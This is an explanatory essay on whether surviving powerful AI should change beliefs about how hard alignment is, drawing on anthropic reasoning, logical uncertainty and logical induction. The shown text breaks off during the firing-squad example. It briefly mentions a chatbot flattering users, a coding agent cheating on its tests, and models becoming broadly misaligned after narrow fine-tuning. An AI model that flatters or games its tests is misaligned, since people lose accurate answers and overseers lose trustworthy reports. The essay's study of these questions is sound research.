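# Can having survived change what we should believe about how hard AI alignment is?

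## What kind of fact is the difficulty of alignment?

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Much of the work on today's systems consists of finding and removing faults that people can see, such as a chatbot that flatters its users or a coding agent that cheats on its tests. The larger worry concerns systems more capable than any human expert. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement from a leading AI developer, compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. People who build a system more capable than themselves are in the novice's position when they try to check its behaviour. Some researchers think that getting this wrong with a powerful enough system could kill everyone.

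The difficulty of alignment is how much skill, effort and luck it takes to align AI systems powerful enough to cause human extinction. Nobody knows how hard alignment is. Anthropic allowed for anything from very easy to impossible, and added that the most pessimistic cases might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Tests on weaker systems may therefore not settle the question, which makes indirect evidence attractive, and survival is one candidate. If humanity builds systems that could cause its extinction and survives, or has already survived the first years of advanced AI, then perhaps alignment was never very hard. Whether that inference is sound depends partly on what kind of fact the difficulty is.

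### Olah's scale

Several recent discussions of the question start from a diagram by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. The diagram is a line with five marks, labelled trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is a problem in theoretical computer science, open since 1971, about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

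Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) to explain where the disagreement lies. Hubinger reasoned that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, alignment sits at the trivial or steam-engine end. Two further problems could make alignment harder. One is "outer alignment", which Hubinger describes as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, where no human can supply the right answer to check against. The other is "inner alignment", making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well in situations nobody can check. Hubinger thought the evidence so far had not ruled out the Apollo level, and doubted that the difficulty reached P versus NP, though it might come close.

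It is less clear what the line measures. The obvious candidate is labour, and *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, tried to express the marks in person-years, using rough estimates produced mostly by AI models. Making steam engines safe took some 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. Apollo took about three and a half million, counting the rocketry that led up to it. P versus NP is further along the line than Apollo, but mathematicians have spent only perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it, and the essay's guess for the whole job is 6,000 to 60,000, about the same as for steam-engine safety. The author concluded that beyond Apollo the scale measures how badly a problem needs a new idea, of a kind that money and staff cannot simply buy, rather than how much work it takes. That conclusion would hold even if the estimates contained large errors. By the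 same rough method, alignment has so far taken between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years.

A second complication is that an easy problem can still kill the people who face it. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, another essay in the same debate, gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769, left out the brakes, and allegedly drove it into a wall. Brakes are easy to invent, but nobody had needed them on a steam pump, and an inventor who dies in the first crash can't add them. The essay describes two ways in which people could similarly fail at easy alignment. Methods that worked on one model could fail on a stronger successor, leaving no second try, or a company could skip the easy work because it fears that a competitor will get there first. One commenter replied that a fair reading of Olah's scale already counts having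 a single try as part of the difficulty. That dispute is partly about what "how hard alignment is" means. The phrase can refer to the technical problem alone or to the problem together with the circumstances in which people face it, and the difficulty is a different kind of fact under each reading.

### The mathematical part, the empirical part and chance

On the technical side, to train a model, engineers choose an architecture, a dataset, a rule for adjusting the network's numerical weights after each batch of data, and a seed, the number from which the software derives all the run's "random" choices. The rest of the run is arithmetic, though ordinary runs rarely repeat exactly. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, and different chips add long sums in different orders. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarizes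 the usual position, which is that engineers can, with care, make training repeatable on one platform, but generally not bit for bit across different hardware or software versions.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn trained a language model of 1.61 billion parameters with a fixed order for every sum and a data sequence that depends only on the seed and the list of files. Each random number is determined by the seed and a position in the sequence, whatever machine computes it. Anyone can therefore replay a step of the run on ordinary hardware and get the same result to the last bit. The recipe, data and seed determine the final weights, as the definition of pi determines its digits. An ordinary run differs only in that its published description leaves out some details, such as the order of the additions. Once those details are specified, it too has only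 one possible output.

Part of the difficulty of alignment is mathematical. Suppose someone writes down a complete training procedure, a dataset, a seed and a precise test of good behaviour. The question of whether the resulting system would pass has the same answer in every possible history, including those in which nobody runs the procedure. The same is true of broader questions, such as what share of all training procedures below a certain length would produce a system that passes.

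The empirical part is what people do about these facts: which methods they find first, how much effort they make, and who builds the powerful systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the gap between the two parts in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster. For decades most neural networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid inside each artificial neuron, and it transmitted the training signal badly through many layers. A far simpler function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, works much better. This was always a mathematical fact, but it is a fact about history that researchers took decades to find and adopt the simpler function. Yudkowsky expects alignment to have simple, robust solutions of this sort, and does not claim that any of its difficulties would defeat human science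 given a hundred years. He fears that people will have to use the equivalent of sigmoids on the one try that counts, so humanity could die even if simple solutions exist.

Chance enters because someone has to pick a seed without knowing which seeds are good. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow task starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They trained 12 open models to write insecure code, using two seeds for each, and compared every one with a twin trained on secure code. Two models became significantly misaligned on both seeds, three on only one, and the other seven on neither. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, scored about one point worse than its twin on a ten-point scale with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and two points worse with the other, which was.

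Because the comparison used only two seeds and a cut-off for significance, some of that difference is probably measurement noise. Chance may also matter less as models grow. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained language models from different seeds and measured how far their next-word predictions differed. The predictions converged, diverged, and then slowly converged again. This second convergence was faster in larger models and did not happen in the smaller ones. This is weak evidence about alignment, because models that make similar predictions on ordinary text may still behave differently where it matters. Still, if the trend holds, luck with the seed would matter less in the systems people worry about most, and luck in research, such as who has which idea in which year, would matter relatively more.

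One can dispute this split, because how hard a problem is depends on who is trying to solve it. Saying that alignment is as hard as Apollo means that people like us, with our tools and institutions, would need about that much work to solve it. The amount of work depends on which methods succeed, who is looking for them, and luck. Similarly, whether P equals NP is pure mathematics, but the difficulty of proving it also depends on human brains and on how many people try.

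The training data also blur the line between mathematical and contingent facts. What a network becomes when trained on a given body of text is a mathematical matter, but the text itself depends on what people happened to write. "What developers intend" is likewise a fact about developers. One could even treat everything as mathematical. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* points out that a coin toss also has a settled outcome given the air currents and muscle movements. In the same way, a complete enough description of the physical world might settle who discovers what. How much counts as mathematical therefore depends on how much one takes as given.

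Even careful writers classify the difficulty differently. Anthropic describes its pessimistic scenario as one in which it is "simply an empirical fact" that humans cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves. If no training procedure could produce a controllable system, that would look more like a theorem. "Empirical" is still a natural word to use, because researchers find such things out by experiment. But as Anthropic notes in the same statement, these experiments are mostly computational, and training a model to see how it behaves means computing one more value of the function.

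### Three kinds of uncertainty

People can be uncertain about the parts of the difficulty in different ways. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain two of these ways with the example of a computer that is about to produce an output from a program you know. You may be unsure of the output because the input depended on a coin toss you did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, or uncertainty about which of several consistent possible worlds is the actual one, and you cannot resolve it without looking at the coin. Or you may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and you have not worked it out, though in principle you could do so just by thinking. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from known rules. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as uncertainty about the consequences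 of one's own beliefs.

Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about who, where or when one is in a world whose contents one already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells a standard case from the philosopher John Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he still does not know that he is the man in the biography, or which of the aisles in the account he is standing in.

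Practical questions usually combine empirical and logical uncertainty, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, and questions about alignment do too. Someone who asks whether a training method will give the world a safe system is logically uncertain about what the method would produce and empirically uncertain about whether anyone will use it. An argument from survival also involves self-location, because the person making it is one of the survivors.

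### Evidence, and observers who might not have been there

The standard account of how evidence should change beliefs is Bayes' rule. For two rival hypotheses its handiest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare two hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other, and multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Suppose an auditor thinks a training method is four times as likely to be unreliable as reliable. The prior odds that it is reliable are then 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. A reliable method would pass a certain test 90 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 30 per cent of the time. If the method passes, the likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3, so the posterior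 odds are 3 to 4 and the probability that the method is reliable rises to 3/7, about 43 per cent. If both kinds of method were equally likely to pass, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 20 per cent.

Using the rule properly requires knowing how the evidence was collected. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) opens with an example that goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. That would suggest that the pond holds no small fish, unless the net cannot catch small fish, in which case such a catch was certain whatever lives in the pond. The observer's own existence can filter evidence as the net does. An observation selection effect is a bias, or a piece of evidence, that arises because an observation requires a living observer. Bostrom's example is the evolution of intelligent life on Earth.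 Anyone who asks how easily such life evolves will find that it evolved on their own planet, however rare it is elsewhere, so long as it was going to evolve somewhere.

Most of the disagreement about how to correct for such effects is between two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer should reason as if drawn at random from the actual observers in their reference class, which is the set of observers among whom they count as a random member. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), hypotheses gain probability in proportion to how many observers in one's situation they imply.

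A thought experiment illustrates the difference. It is a larger version of the Incubator, which Bostrom analyses in the chapter *Observation Selection Theory*. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows the set-up, but nobody can see their room number at first. You wake up in one of the rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

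Under SSA, with everyone in the experiment in the reference class, your probability of heads on waking should be one half, because a random member of the class would wake in a room like yours whichever way the coin fell. When you then learn that you are in room 1, you should become almost sure of heads, because this was certain on heads and had a chance of one in a thousand on tails, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Under SIA, you should be almost sure of tails on waking, because tails implies a thousand times as many people in your situation. Learning that you are in room 1 then multiplies the odds of heads by the same 1,000 and brings your probability back to one half.

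| Rule and reference class | Probability of heads on waking | After learning that you are in room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, everyone in the experiment | 1/2 | 1000/1001, about 99.9% |
| SSA, only people who know just what you know | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA, everyone in the experiment plus a million outsiders | about 0.1% | about 1/2 |
| SIA | 1/1001, about 0.1% | 1/2 |

The two middle rows show how much SSA depends on the reference class. Bostrom's chapter defends the move in the second row. He applies the sampling rule to moments in an observer's life and puts observers who have learned something important in a different class from those who have not. This prevents the large shift towards heads without using SIA, which he rejects. The third row adds a million people who live elsewhere however the coin falls. If they belong to the class, being in the experiment is unlikely, but about a thousand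 times more likely if the coin landed tails, so SSA gives nearly the same answers as SIA. No agreed principle determines who belongs in the class.

### The puzzle

Now suppose the evidence is survival rather than the auditor's test, and the odds that alignment is easy rather than hard are 1 to 4. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* offers an off-the-cuff figure of 10 per cent for extinction through misalignment in a world where alignment is easy and its methods carry over to stronger systems. That makes the chance of survival 90 per cent if alignment is easy, and we can say it is 30 per cent if alignment is hard. If humanity builds the systems and survives, then by the auditor's arithmetic the probability that alignment was easy rises from 20 to 43 per cent.

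But nobody could have observed the opposite. If the evidence is only that observers find themselves alive, it was certain under either hypothesis, like the catch of large fish. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability stays at 20 per cent.

The mathematical part of the difficulty adds a further problem. When a coin lands heads, it could have landed tails, and one can ask who would have been alive in that case and what they would have seen. If the mathematics of alignment is favourable, it could not have been otherwise. The "hard" hypothesis then describes no possible history in which to count survivors and victims, just as there is no possible history in which the 87,653rd digit of pi is different. Yet a person who has not worked out the mathematics cannot rule the hypothesis out, and has to estimate how likely survival would have been if it were true.

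## How can evidence change a belief about a mathematical fact?

Mathematicians often become more confident in a claim before anyone has proved it. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant and colleagues recall that this tempted them to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs are only two apart. Opinion shifted further on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere. The philosopher David Corfield quotes the topologist John Morgan on this shift in the discussion below Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), an introduction to the subject for mathematicians. Experts had no settled view until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that implied the Poincaré conjecture, and found evidence for other parts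 of the broader conjecture. Experts then came to agree that the Poincaré conjecture was true, years before anyone proved it.

These changes of mind look perfectly reasonable, yet standard probability theory has no room for them.

### Why the standard theory leaves no room for doubt

By a rule of probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Drawing the ace of spades implies drawing a spade, so a spade must be at least as likely as the ace. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic whatever else one assumes, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be just as certain of the digit. If the claim is false, the same reasoning makes its negation certain and gives the claim a probability of 0. Either way, the natural answer of one tenth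 breaks the rule. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of 0, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them.

The theory describes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of what they know, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Such a reasoner has nothing to learn from a proof or a calculation.

The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1967 that this can be bad advice. To comply with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could extend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

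The usual defence of the theory makes the problem worse. Bruno de Finetti and others argued that a person whose probabilities break the rules is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose you will sell tickets for 10 cents each that pay a dollar if the digit is a 7. If it is, a bookmaker who has computed the digit can buy your tickets and make 90 cents on each. By de Finetti's standard you have been irrational. But the bookmaker only needed to know some mathematics that you did not, so the loss looks more like a sign of ignorance than of bad reasoning.

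Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane of Carnegie Mellon University took up Savage's challenge in an article called "What kind of uncertainty is that?" and returned to it in the slides *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019). They consider two existing strategies. One is to relax the requirements on which combinations of statements must have probabilities. The other comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a "stooge", an assistant who hides from the statistician exactly which quantity is in question. A statistician who knows only that the assistant has picked some digit can give each possible value a probability of one tenth without breaking any rule. But the statistician then has to ignore relevant evidence about which digit the assistant picked, and the theory normally requires people to use all their evidence.

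Their own proposal keeps the theory as it is. It treats a person who gives probability one tenth to each value of a particular digit as incoherent, and measures the degree of incoherence by the loss that a bookmaker could guarantee, relative to the size of the stakes. On this measure, a person can improve by thinking, since a calculation can reduce the guaranteed loss. The measure is less helpful for choosing a price beforehand, because the guaranteed loss depends on the true digit. The bettor cannot work it out without doing the calculation that the bet was meant to avoid.

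### Learning that one thing follows from another

Also in 1967, Ian Hacking proposed a more modest reasoner, for whom the rule about implication applies only once they know that A implies B. Before anyone has computed the digit, you may give any particular value a probability of one tenth, but you have to revise that probability when you see the calculation. This allows doubt about mathematics, but as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, rules that take effect when a proof arrives don't settle which probabilities to hold before then. Someone who was 99.9 per cent sure, for no reason, that a remote digit is a 7 would also satisfy Hacking's conditions.

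Another repair came from a puzzle in the philosophy of science. Mercury's orbit turns slowly around the sun, slightly faster than Newton's theory can explain. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for it, and physicists took it as strong evidence for the new theory. But if everyone is already certain of the evidence, its probability is 1 on every hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody's beliefs should change.

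Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) proposes a solution, which is to treat "this theory implies that evidence" as a statement that can have a probability below 1 until someone does the derivation. People then update on the derivation as they would on any other news. Physicists already knew how Mercury moved, and they learned from Einstein that general relativity implies that motion.

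In an example from Corfield, you have worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50 per cent sure that it is right. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but not that your formula agrees with it. A correct formula was certain to agree. Corfield puts the probability that the formula is wrong and agrees anyway at 10 per cent, so a wrong formula would agree one time in five. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, so even odds become 5 to 1, and your confidence rises to about 83 per cent.

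If the formula is correct, it is correct in every possible world. You can still estimate that one in five wrong formulas would pass a check of this kind, without imagining a universe with different geometry, because you have seen plenty of wrong formulas.

Philosophers still dispute whether Garber solved the puzzle about Mercury. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), argues that Garber's approach and its successors have serious internal difficulties, and that a standard Bayesian can deal with old evidence without these approaches. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that later versions, which allow a theory to explain the evidence without strictly implying it, are either unsound or poorly motivated. Even if these critics are right about Mercury, the person with the formula seems right to become more confident, and a theory of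 evidence has to allow for that.

### Logically impossible worlds

Philosophers often represent what a person is unsure about as a set of possible worlds, one for each way things could be, given what the person knows. The same mathematical facts hold in all of these worlds, so this model again makes the person logically omniscient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds*, people in such a model believe every logical truth and every consequence of their beliefs, and they never hold inconsistent beliefs.

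In the 1970s Jaakko Hintikka, one of the founders of this way of modelling knowledge, suggested adding logically impossible worlds, and Veikko Rantala worked out formal versions. A logically impossible world, in this sense, is a description in which a mathematical falsehood holds but which a limited reasoner cannot yet rule out. If you do not know the 87,653rd digit of pi, you can spread your belief over ten worlds, one for each value, without knowing which nine are impossible.

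People reason about impossible situations, and some of that reasoning is better than the rest. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought he had squared the circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible. The encyclopedia's example is that if Hobbes had succeeded, mathematicians would have been amazed. That seems true, whereas it seems false that Kennedy would then have escaped assassination. Ordinary logic can't distinguish the two claims, because it lets everything follow from a contradiction. An example on LessWrong is a bet on whether a remote digit of pi is odd, where you give the wrong answer a probability of one half. If the wrong answer were true, anything would follow, including that you win a billion dollars, so the bet should be worth at least half a billion to you. To avoid this result, an impossible world must leave out some of what follows from its contents.

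Leaving things out raises the main objection to impossible worlds, which is that if logic can fail in a world, something has to determine where it fails. If every description counts as a world, then in some worlds the digit is both a 7 and a 3, and in others "A and B" is true but A is false. You could then be sure of "A and B" and still have any degree of belief in A. Any pattern of belief would fit some set of worlds, so the model would place no constraints on belief.

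The natural reply is to admit only worlds whose contradictions are not obvious. This requires a limit on the number of reasoning steps, because a long proof is a chain of short, obvious ones. If a world must contain whatever follows from its contents by one obvious step, it must also contain what follows from that by another, and so on to the end of every proof, which makes the reasoner logically omniscient again. With a limit, we could admit a world if the reasoner would not find a contradiction in it within, for example, a thousand steps. The number is arbitrary, but real reasoners do run out of time at some point, and someone who thinks for longer should be able to rule out more worlds.

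Garrabrant and colleagues define a world as any assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences. Each day they admit the worlds that agree with everything proved so far and that treat words such as "and" and "not" correctly. This rule always excludes a world where the digit both is and is not a 7, but it allows a world with the wrong digit until someone's calculation rules it out. The rule does not determine how much weight each admitted world should have.

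### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues built on this foundation with a theory called logical induction, which uses an imaginary stock market to find the weights.

The market needs a supply of established facts. A community of mathematicians could provide one by submitting machine-checked proofs to a public database, so that the list of proved statements grows every day. On day n, the database might contain every theorem of basic arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner should judge how likely a statement is to be true without waiting for its proof to appear in the database.

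Every mathematical sentence has a share, which is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner posts a price for each share every day and must buy or sell at that price. These prices are the reasoner's probabilities. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a belief of 50 per cent means that anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents.

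Traders then look for mistakes in the prices. A trader is a rule for what to buy and sell, given the date and the history of prices. A computer must be able to work out the trader's orders reasonably fast (in polynomial time), and the orders must change smoothly as prices change. The smoothness condition deals with sentences such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, there would be no price at which the market settles. When orders change smoothly, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

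A trader exploits the market if the trader's possible losses stay below some fixed limit while the possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until a proof appears in the database, the trader risks at most 50 cents a day. After that, each purchase earns a certain profit of 50 cents. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If A and B are both unprovable but "A or B" is a theorem, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost five dollars in total and are worth at least ten.

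A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this condition. Roughly, the program combines all the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and then searches for prices at which the combined trader would not trade. The condition is a weaker version of the Dutch book test, because these traders can use only patterns they can find with limited computing, whereas de Finetti's bookmaker could use any mathematical fact.

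The test is still strong enough to make the reasoner give each possible value of a remote digit of pi a probability of one tenth. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing shares in claims of the form "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents. A trader could sell one share for each new digit and would pay out a dollar about one time in ten. The average profit would be 5 cents a share, so the total would grow without limit. If the price stayed at 5 cents, the trader could profit by buying instead. The price has to settle at 10 cents to prevent both strategies from working.

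This argument assumes that no trader can efficiently pick out digits that are more likely than usual to be 7s. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digits at positions that grow too fast for any trader to calculate the digits in time. Mathematicians have not proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are 7s, as Yuan notes, so the figure also rests on an observed pattern.

Logical inductors similarly learn which sources to trust. Garrabrant and colleagues compare one to the careful mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many striking formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan, often without proofs. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to believe the next before checking it. If a method reliably generates true statements, a logical inductor comes to give them high probabilities long before they are proved.

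The market can also define how likely A would be if B were true, even when B is a mathematical claim that may be false. This conditional probability is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that prices adjusted in this way still resist exploitation with B counted among the axioms. The division fails when someone refutes B and its price goes to zero, but until then nobody needs to describe a whole world in which B holds.

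These guarantees, however, concern only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices settle near the right value "in a timely manner", meaning that the error eventually stays below any level you choose, but they put no bound on how long that takes. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one even if all its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the theory permits a price of one cent, or of 99, on any single proposition at any given date. They describe their own algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Someone who wants to know how hard alignment is has one proposition, or a handful, and wants an answer within a few years.

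A long record may not help much either if many claims depend on one fact. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence in which a billion consecutive sentences are all true or all false, depending on whether one remote digit of pi is even. The right probability for each sentence is one half, but a reasoner who gives that answer will look badly wrong about all of them. If a few mathematical facts determine whether most alignment methods work, forecasts about those methods could likewise fail together.

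### Someone else chooses the proofs

The order in which people see evidence about mathematics can greatly affect what they believe. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, imagines a mathematician who updates by Bayes' rule on each new proof, and a "troll" who chooses which proofs to show. Demski shows that the troll can push the mathematician's belief in an unsettled claim as high or as low as the troll likes, without ever lying.

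In the simplest version, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, the troll starts with a claim X that the mathematician thinks is 50 per cent likely. The troll then looks for a theorem T that the mathematician has not seen proved and would think at most 50 per cent likely if X were true. Such a theorem always exists, because otherwise a computer could use the mathematician's probabilities to separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and logicians have shown that no program can do this for all sentences.

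The troll then proves that X implies T, which must hold because T is true regardless of X. Before the proof, the mathematician gave 25 per cent to "X and T", 25 per cent to "X but not T", and 50 per cent to "not X". The proof rules out "X but not T" and leaves the other two in the ratio 25 to 50, so the probability of X falls to one third. A second theorem of the same kind lowers it to one fifth, a third lowers it to one ninth, and after ten rounds it is below a tenth of a per cent. To raise the probability instead, the troll picks a false sentence and proves that it implies X.

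Something like this can happen without a troll. Demski notes that people who hear about the Banach–Tarski paradox may come to doubt the axiom of choice, a basic principle of set theory. The paradox is a theorem, proved using the axiom, that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. A person who heard only about the axiom's strange consequences would doubt it more than one who had also heard about its useful ones. Demski worried more about mathematicians misleading themselves through their choice of what to prove next than about hostile outsiders. The trick also doesn't require a very powerful troll. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, a follow-up, sketches how a weaker troll could succeed using theorems that each shift the belief by less.

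The problem resembles Eddington's net, which catches only large fish, and one remedy for both is to consider how the evidence was collected. A colleague of Demski's compared the problem to judging the colours in a ball pit from the balls someone hands you. You would draw one conclusion if they were picking balls at random and a different one if they were picking out the red ones.

*An Untrollable Mathematician*, by Demski, presents Sam Eisenstat's mathematical version of this idea. Eisenstat's mathematician gives every sentence a fixed positive weight and imagines a process that draws sentences one at a time, at random according to their weights, and skips any that contradict those already drawn. When a sentence is proved, the mathematician updates on its having been drawn at that point, which is more specific than its being true. As long as X is unsettled, the process might draw it next,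 so its probability can never fall below its weight. For the same reason, its probability can never rise above one minus the weight of "not X". If the same theorems eventually arrive, the mathematician's beliefs also converge to the same values whatever the order.

These limits can be very wide. If X and its negation each have a weight of one in a million, the guarantee allows a troll to move the mathematician from near-certainty that X is false to near-certainty that it is true. Eisenstat's mathematician also assumes that nature draws sentences at random, which is false when a troll chooses them. The result limits the damage from selected proofs but gives no method for correcting for a particular selection. A logical inductor is also safe from trolls, as a reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out, but it does not follow Bayes' rule exactly.

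### Is doubt about mathematics really different?

Some people think the whole subject rests on a false contrast between mathematical and empirical uncertainty. *What's the deal with logical uncertainty?* opens with this view and compares an unknown digit of pi with a coin that has already landed inside an opaque box. In both cases only one answer is true, and a person who says "50 per cent" gives some probability to a falsehood. A computer would settle the digit, and some way of seeing through the box would settle the coin. One can also treat both as typical members of a group, since half of all coin tosses like this one land heads and about half of the digits you know nothing about are odd. This is close to the trick with Good's stooge, but the dissenters don't think it discards relevant information, because ignoring a digit's position loses nothing if you have no idea how the position relates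 to the value.

Cryptographers already reason in this way. To find out whether a huge number is prime, software repeatedly runs a test, each time with a randomly chosen smaller number. A prime always passes, while a number that is not prime passes at most a quarter of the time. A number of about a thousand digits, picked at random, has roughly one chance in 2,300 of being prime. After six passes the likelihood ratio is at least 4⁶, or 4,096, so the number is at least 64 per cent likely to be prime. After ten passes it is over 99.7 per cent likely to be prime. These probabilities follow from ordinary probability theory, without a proof that the number is prime.

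Other participants replied that the difference appears when people update their beliefs. To condition on an empirical fact, we keep the consistent worlds in which it holds and look at what else is true in them. We can't do this with a mathematical falsehood, because it holds in no consistent world. One participant asked what probability we should give to P = NP if we suppose that the trillionth digit of pi is odd. Another observed that thinking about a mathematical question changes our mathematical beliefs, so we can't reason first and then update, as we can with a coin. The dissenter answered that these problems are harder than guessing a digit but are no reason to refuse to guess.

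The dissenters are right about digits and primes, where there are many similar cases and the test's behavior is well known. But as their opponents say, there is no general method for working out how one mathematical claim bears on another. The difficulty of alignment lies somewhere in between. People have some idea of how research tends to go when a problem is hard, but they don't have a huge number of similar facts to compare alignment's difficulty with.

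### A calculator and a digit of pi

This example doesn't depend on the disputed theory. You want to know a digit of pi far past the decimal point, and you start by giving each possible value a probability of one tenth. Your calculator gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time, whatever the true digit, and it shows a 7.

If the digit is a 7, the calculator had a 99 per cent chance of displaying a 7. If the digit is something else, the calculator must have made a mistake, which happens 1 per cent of the time, and the mistake must have produced a 7. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, the chance of both happening was one ninth of 1 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.01/9, which is 891. The prior odds were 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 99 to 1, and the probability that the digit is a 7 is 99 per cent.

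The answer depends on how the calculator goes wrong:

| Calculator | Chance of showing 7 if the digit is 7 | Chance of showing 7 if it is not | Probability that the digit is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time, errors spread evenly | 99% | 0.11% | 99% |
| Right 99% of the time, every error shows a 7 | 99% | 1% | about 92% |
| Display stuck at 7 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The third column is for what the calculator would have shown if the digit were not a 7. If the digit is a 7, it could never have been anything else, but you can still fill in the column because you know how the machine works and how it has done on other digits. Its circuits carry out the calculation, so what it displays depends on the digit. A stuck display doesn't depend on the digit, so the 7 it shows is no evidence. The same arithmetic applies when philosophers use an unknown digit as a "logical coin", in place of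 a coin toss, in thought experiments about copies of a person. The arithmetic covers only what to believe, so it leaves open whether an agent should always act on what it learns about logic.

In general, a physical observation is evidence about a mathematical claim when the process that produced the observation depends on whether the claim is true. A digit of pi printed in a reference book is evidence because someone computed it before the book was printed. A coin toss is no evidence about a digit of pi, because nothing about the coin depends on that digit. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which in turn depends on how closely the process follows the mathematics.

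A training run easily meets the condition because it is a long calculation. A trained system's good behaviour in a test is evidence about what the training procedure produces, provided that a bad procedure would often have led to a different result. Survival depends less closely on the mathematics of alignment, because effort and luck also matter. As with the calculator, estimating how likely people would have been to survive if the mathematics were unfavourable requires knowledge of the process, in this case how people find methods, test them and decide what to build.

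## Is surviving a danger evidence that the danger was small?

The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad story has become a standard test for arguments about survival. *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument*, a LessWrong essay, describes a dozen expert marksmen who fire at a blindfolded prisoner from a few metres away. The prisoner finds that he is still alive. He might suspect that they meant to miss, or he might decide that his survival needs no explanation, because he would not be around to wonder about it if they had hit him.

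Suppose each of the twelve marksmen in a firing squad misses one time in a hundred when trying to hit the prisoner. If their misses are independent, the probability that all twelve miss is 1 in 10²⁴. If the squad has agreed to spare him, they are almost certain to all miss. So even if the prisoner had put the chance of such an agreement at one in a million, the odds in its favour after he survives are about 10¹⁸ to 1.

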